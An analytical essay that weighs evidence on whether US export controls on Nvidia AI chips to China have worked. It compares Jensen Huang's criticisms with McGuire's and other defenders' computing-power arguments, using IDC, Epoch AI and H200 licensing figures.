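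The best evidence for Beijing's influence is that H20 sales were weak after Washington reversed course that summer. Nvidia blamed this partly on competition in China. Chinese chips did improve in 2025, but it's hard to see how they could have cut H20 sales from $64 million a day to about half a million within six months, as an instruction from a regulator could.

### The H200 in 2026

Demand for the H200 is a better test of whether Chinese companies had lost interest in Nvidia, because the chip is much faster than anything Nvidia could sell to China in 2025. If they had lost interest, they would have had little reason to ask for it.

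Companies sought permission to send 3.4 million chips to China, according to committee records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That is almost as many as all vendors shipped there in 2025. Actual demand may be lower, since applicants who expect Washington to cut their requests have a reason to ask for more, and two distributors may apply to supply the same customer. Still, even a quarter of the requested chips would be more than Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of 2026.

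The US government approved 879,868 of these chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". The US had approved only about a quarter of the chips companies asked for, and hardly any of the approved chips had arrived by July. US limits still mattered, but Beijing's approval process is the more likely obstacle for the chips that already had American licenses.

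Some H200s did reach China in the summer. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, there in its quarter to late October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an illustrative $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the approved number.

This revenue also casts doubt on the report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. If $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost only $4,000, far too little for an H200. Either the stockpile is much smaller than reported, or most of it reached Hong Kong through sales that Nvidia did not count as licensed sales to China.

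In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and left them out of its forecast. This doesn't show how much influence each government had, because Beijing was withholding import approvals while members of Congress were pressing for tighter controls.

Better Chinese chips, or at least more of them, have played a larger part in 2026. If Nvidia had shipped 1.21 million cards in the first half of the year, as it did a year earlier, and other vendors had shipped what they actually did:

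Nvidia's share = 1.21 ÷ (2.01 + 0.53) ≈ 48%

If Nvidia's sales had held steady, its share would still have fallen from 64% to 48% because other vendors grew. The decline in its own sales lowered its share further, to 34%. The two changes each account for about half of the fall, although some buyers turned to Chinese vendors only because they couldn't get Nvidia's chips.

### Huang's case against the controls

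Huang told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that "the export control was a failure". The controls were meant to slow China down, but in his view they gave local companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support to accelerate their development". *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) also reports his claim that half of the world's AI researchers are in China and will use Chinese chips if they can't get enough of Nvidia's. By his reasoning, a ban moves their work onto a competitor's hardware without stopping it.

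He later put more weight on the cost to the United States. In October 2025 he told Citadel Securities that American policy had made the country "lose one of the largest markets in the world". In May 2026 he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, and he blamed Washington's limits on chips, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026). But Washington had by then licensed hundreds of thousands of chips for China, so his explanation fits the spring of 2025 much better than the spring of 2026. "Conceded" is also an exaggeration if it refers to every kind of accelerator, because Nvidia was still the largest vendor in IDC's count for that half-year.

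People outside Nvidia make the same argument. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* accepts that the controls delayed projects and forced Chinese companies to use worse technology, but argues that uncertainty about American supply led many of them to invest in "alternatives they can control". On this view, delaying China by a few years is not worth it if the country ends up with a chip industry that no longer needs American products.

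Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. Huang has put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, and Nvidia would gain from access to it whether or not the sales helped the United States. The argument could still be right, but Nvidia's interest is a reason to check his numbers, especially since his claims of a 95% share and then a share of zero don't match IDC's figures.

Nvidia's results also show little sign of the loss. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 103% in the quarter to October 2026. Revenue was $57 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), so the new total was about $116 billion. The licensed Hopper sales to China made up 2% of that total.

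One reason is that Nvidia's other customers have wanted more chips than it could supply. VectorShift's summary of the 2025 call lists persistent supply constraints and notes that cloud companies were sold out. A chip that Nvidia can't sell in China may therefore go to someone else at a similar price, although Nvidia had to write off some H20s. Losing China would cost Nvidia much more if worldwide demand weakened.

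### The defenders' case

McGuire gives the most detailed defense of the export controls. He argues that they were meant to hinder China's ability to develop and run AI models at scale, which takes enormous numbers of chips. Market share in China doesn't measure that ability, because Huawei can win most of its home market and still fall further behind if that market gets too few chips.

He forecasts each company's total computing power by multiplying the number of chips it makes by their speed. On what he calls very aggressive assumptions, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, it would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He also expected Nvidia's best chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times by late 2027.

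IDC's count suggests that the aggressive scenario was the right one for 2025, since it puts Huawei at 812,000 cards. McGuire's more moderate estimate was 400,000, only half that. But his conclusion survives the correction. Huawei's cards provided about 550,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. McGuire puts Nvidia's output at 4.5 million chips, 80% of them from the Blackwell generation:

Nvidia's output = 3.6 million × 2.5 + 0.9 million × 1 ≈ 9.9 million H100-equivalents

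Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's = 0.55 ÷ 9.9 ≈ 5.6%

Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 put Huawei's output of computing power at just below 4% of Nvidia's, close to McGuire's forecast. Huawei's output is growing each year but falling as a share of Nvidia's.

Other defenders also set a modest standard for success. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the controls were meant to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress, not to end it. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also argues for judging the policy by computing power. It estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, and that the gap in computing power would be wider because American chips are faster.

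Some of the best evidence for this side comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

McGuire has a stake in the outcome too. He worked on technology and national security at the White House under Biden, when the government wrote the main rules, as ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* notes. But his calculations use public figures, so others can check them.

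The critics' strongest reply is that the controls have limited China's chips much more than its AI models. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had slowed China's chipmaking but had "not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". It also suggested that the controls may have made it harder to serve models to many users, since DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model.

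Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing gray market have undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. ChinaTalk estimates that about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies comes from chips that are rented abroad or smuggled in, which supports part of this argument. Defenders of the controls answer that this is a reason to close the gaps, as the US tried to do in November 2026 by restricting rentals.

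### Would Beijing have let Nvidia keep its share?

If Beijing would have pushed Nvidia out anyway, the United States gave up little by imposing the controls. Defenders of the controls can point to Chinese efforts that began years before the 2022 rules. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and included greater self-sufficiency in chips in its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip in 2018. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues that China already has a motive to close the gap and that selling it chips would not remove it.

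But Nvidia still had about 85% of the market in 2022, eight years after China set up the fund. Beijing could want a domestic industry without making companies give up a better product, and nearly all of its known measures against Nvidia came after US restrictions. The Associated Press reports that Chinese chipmakers rushed to become self-sufficient after Washington cut off Huawei in 2019.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the main new evidence. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. If he had been right, Beijing should have let H200s in freely once Trump offered them, but it rationed them. McGuire seems to have been at least partly wrong, but the rationing supports his side of the debate, because a government that restricts H200s while its companies face a severe chip shortage was unlikely to accept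 Nvidia's dominance for good.

Huang's supporters can argue that Washington's own actions made Beijing cautious. Within five months, the US government stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again and then asked for a share of the revenue. They can say that any government would then hesitate to depend on the next chip. Nobody can observe how Beijing would have behaved without the controls. The nearest comparison is Micron. Beijing restricted its ordinary memory chips in 2023, while Washington still allowed Micron to sell them in China. But the restriction came seven months after the October 2022 US export rules and may have been retaliation.

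If Washington kept H200 licenses open for a year or two and Beijing then approved imports freely, a recovery in Nvidia's share would count against the defenders of the controls. If Beijing kept rationing Nvidia's chips despite a stable, permissive American policy, that would count against Huang.

This test may never take place. Huang resigned in November 2026 amid a personal scandal and returned 11 days later, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), and Congress has since scrutinized Nvidia's compliance. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, thinks the scrutiny has made tighter controls more likely, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026) reports.

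### How much did the lost sales help Chinese chipmakers?

The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's chips, which sends customers to Chinese vendors. It also restricts exports of manufacturing equipment and memory, which makes it harder for those vendors to fill the orders. Huang's complaint is about the chip limits, but much of the evidence that the policy works concerns the limits on equipment and memory.

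AI Frontiers argues that without the equipment controls, SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019, probably bought many more, and might have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. The argument is speculative, and the article relied on the US estimate that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. IDC's count makes the article's description of China as a "marginal producer" look too dismissive, but many of Huawei's cards contained dies from TSMC, so they are weak evidence of what SMIC could do.

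Losing Nvidia as a competitor probably did little to raise Huawei's output in 2025, because Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory and extra orders would mostly have lengthened its waiting list. The revenue could still have helped. Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, and it expects $12 billion in 2026, according to *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an article in the opinion newsletter Dossier that blames the controls for China's progress. The 2025 figure comes to about $9,200 for each Huawei card IDC counted, which is plausible next to Cambricon's $7,800.

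Suppose Huawei would have sold only half as many cards if Nvidia had been free to compete. At Cambricon's profit margin of about 55%:

Extra gross profit = $7.5 billion × 50% × 55% ≈ $2.1 billion

That is 8% of the roughly $27 billion that Huawei spent on research and development in 2025. Huawei could have paid for Ascend without that money. The extra sales mattered much more to Cambricon, which has no phone or network business to support it. Cambricon's gross profit in 2025 was three times its research budget. Huang's claim that the controls funded his rivals is therefore stronger for the smaller companies than for Huawei, the rival he mentions most.

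The White House's belief that Huawei was advancing quickly reportedly influenced its H200 decision. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a press report that officials expected production of Huawei's 910C to reach "a few million" in 2026 and believed that its CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. But the Huawei system has 384 chips and Nvidia's has 72, so Huawei needs over five times as many chips to match it.

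The forecast of Huawei's production, which officials relied on in part to argue for selling the H200, looks far too high a year later. Epoch AI's median estimate for the 910C in 2026 is only 430,000 units.

Other developments in 2026 support Huang's view. McGuire had expected the Ascend 960 to become the first Huawei chip to beat the H200 in late 2027, but the first version of the 960 is now due early that year. Domestic demand also gives Chinese memory makers a reason to start selling high-bandwidth memory while most of what they produce is still defective.

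The next year should provide useful evidence, because Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out. If Huawei's output stalls in 2027 despite strong demand, equipment and memory are still limiting production, and Huang has overstated how much Nvidia's lost sales helped Huawei. McGuire's case would be much weaker if Huawei's computing power rose well above 4% of Nvidia's instead of falling toward 2%, especially if the chips were made entirely in China.

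### Does selling chips give the United States lasting influence?

Huang and the Trump administration argue that China should build its AI on American technology. According to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), the administration claims that H200 sales will raise American chipmakers' market share while preserving the US lead in hardware. Companies that write their software for Nvidia's CUDA platform find it expensive to switch to another platform, so each sale should make the next one easier.

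This dependence has lasted surprisingly long. Four years after the first controls, Chinese labs still seem to prefer Nvidia for training their most advanced models, and the applications for 3.4 million chips suggest they would buy many more. But the dependence is weakening for inference, as DeepSeek's work on Ascend shows. Huang can reasonably say that DeepSeek would have had less reason to do this work if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

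The benefit of this dependence to the United States is less clear. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that people who use American chips don't necessarily use American models. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 to become the world's most popular family of open-source models, and many of its users are Western companies that run it on American hardware. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, fears that China would use freely sold Nvidia chips to overtake the United States in AI.

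Chips also give Washington leverage over a Chinese company only if it can credibly threaten to cut off supply, and each threat gives the company another reason to switch suppliers. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) made this point during the pressure on Nvidia in November 2026, quoting experts who say it could speed up the move to domestic chips. Beijing would like Washington to believe this, but the move did speed up after the H20 stop.

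As a compromise, Phillips-Robins and Tan propose allowing some chip sales as long as America's total computing power stays ahead of China's, instead of judging sales by whether each chip is a generation behind. This would preserve part of Nvidia's business without letting China catch up by buying chips, but it wouldn't affect whether Beijing approves the imports.

The companies that receive H200s will provide the most direct evidence on influence. If they reduce their work on Ascend once they have enough Nvidia chips, Huang is right that sales preserve dependence. If they train on the H200s while continuing to move their software to Ascend, the sales mainly give China computing power during the transition.

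How widely Chinese AI chips are adopted abroad will test the case for the controls. McGuire found no large AI data center outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. AI Frontiers identified only one announced export of Ascend chips, 3,000 for Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement. Huawei's chip shortage still limits what it can offer abroad. If large numbers of foreign developers start building on Ascend anyway, the controls will have helped create the international competitor that Huang warned about.
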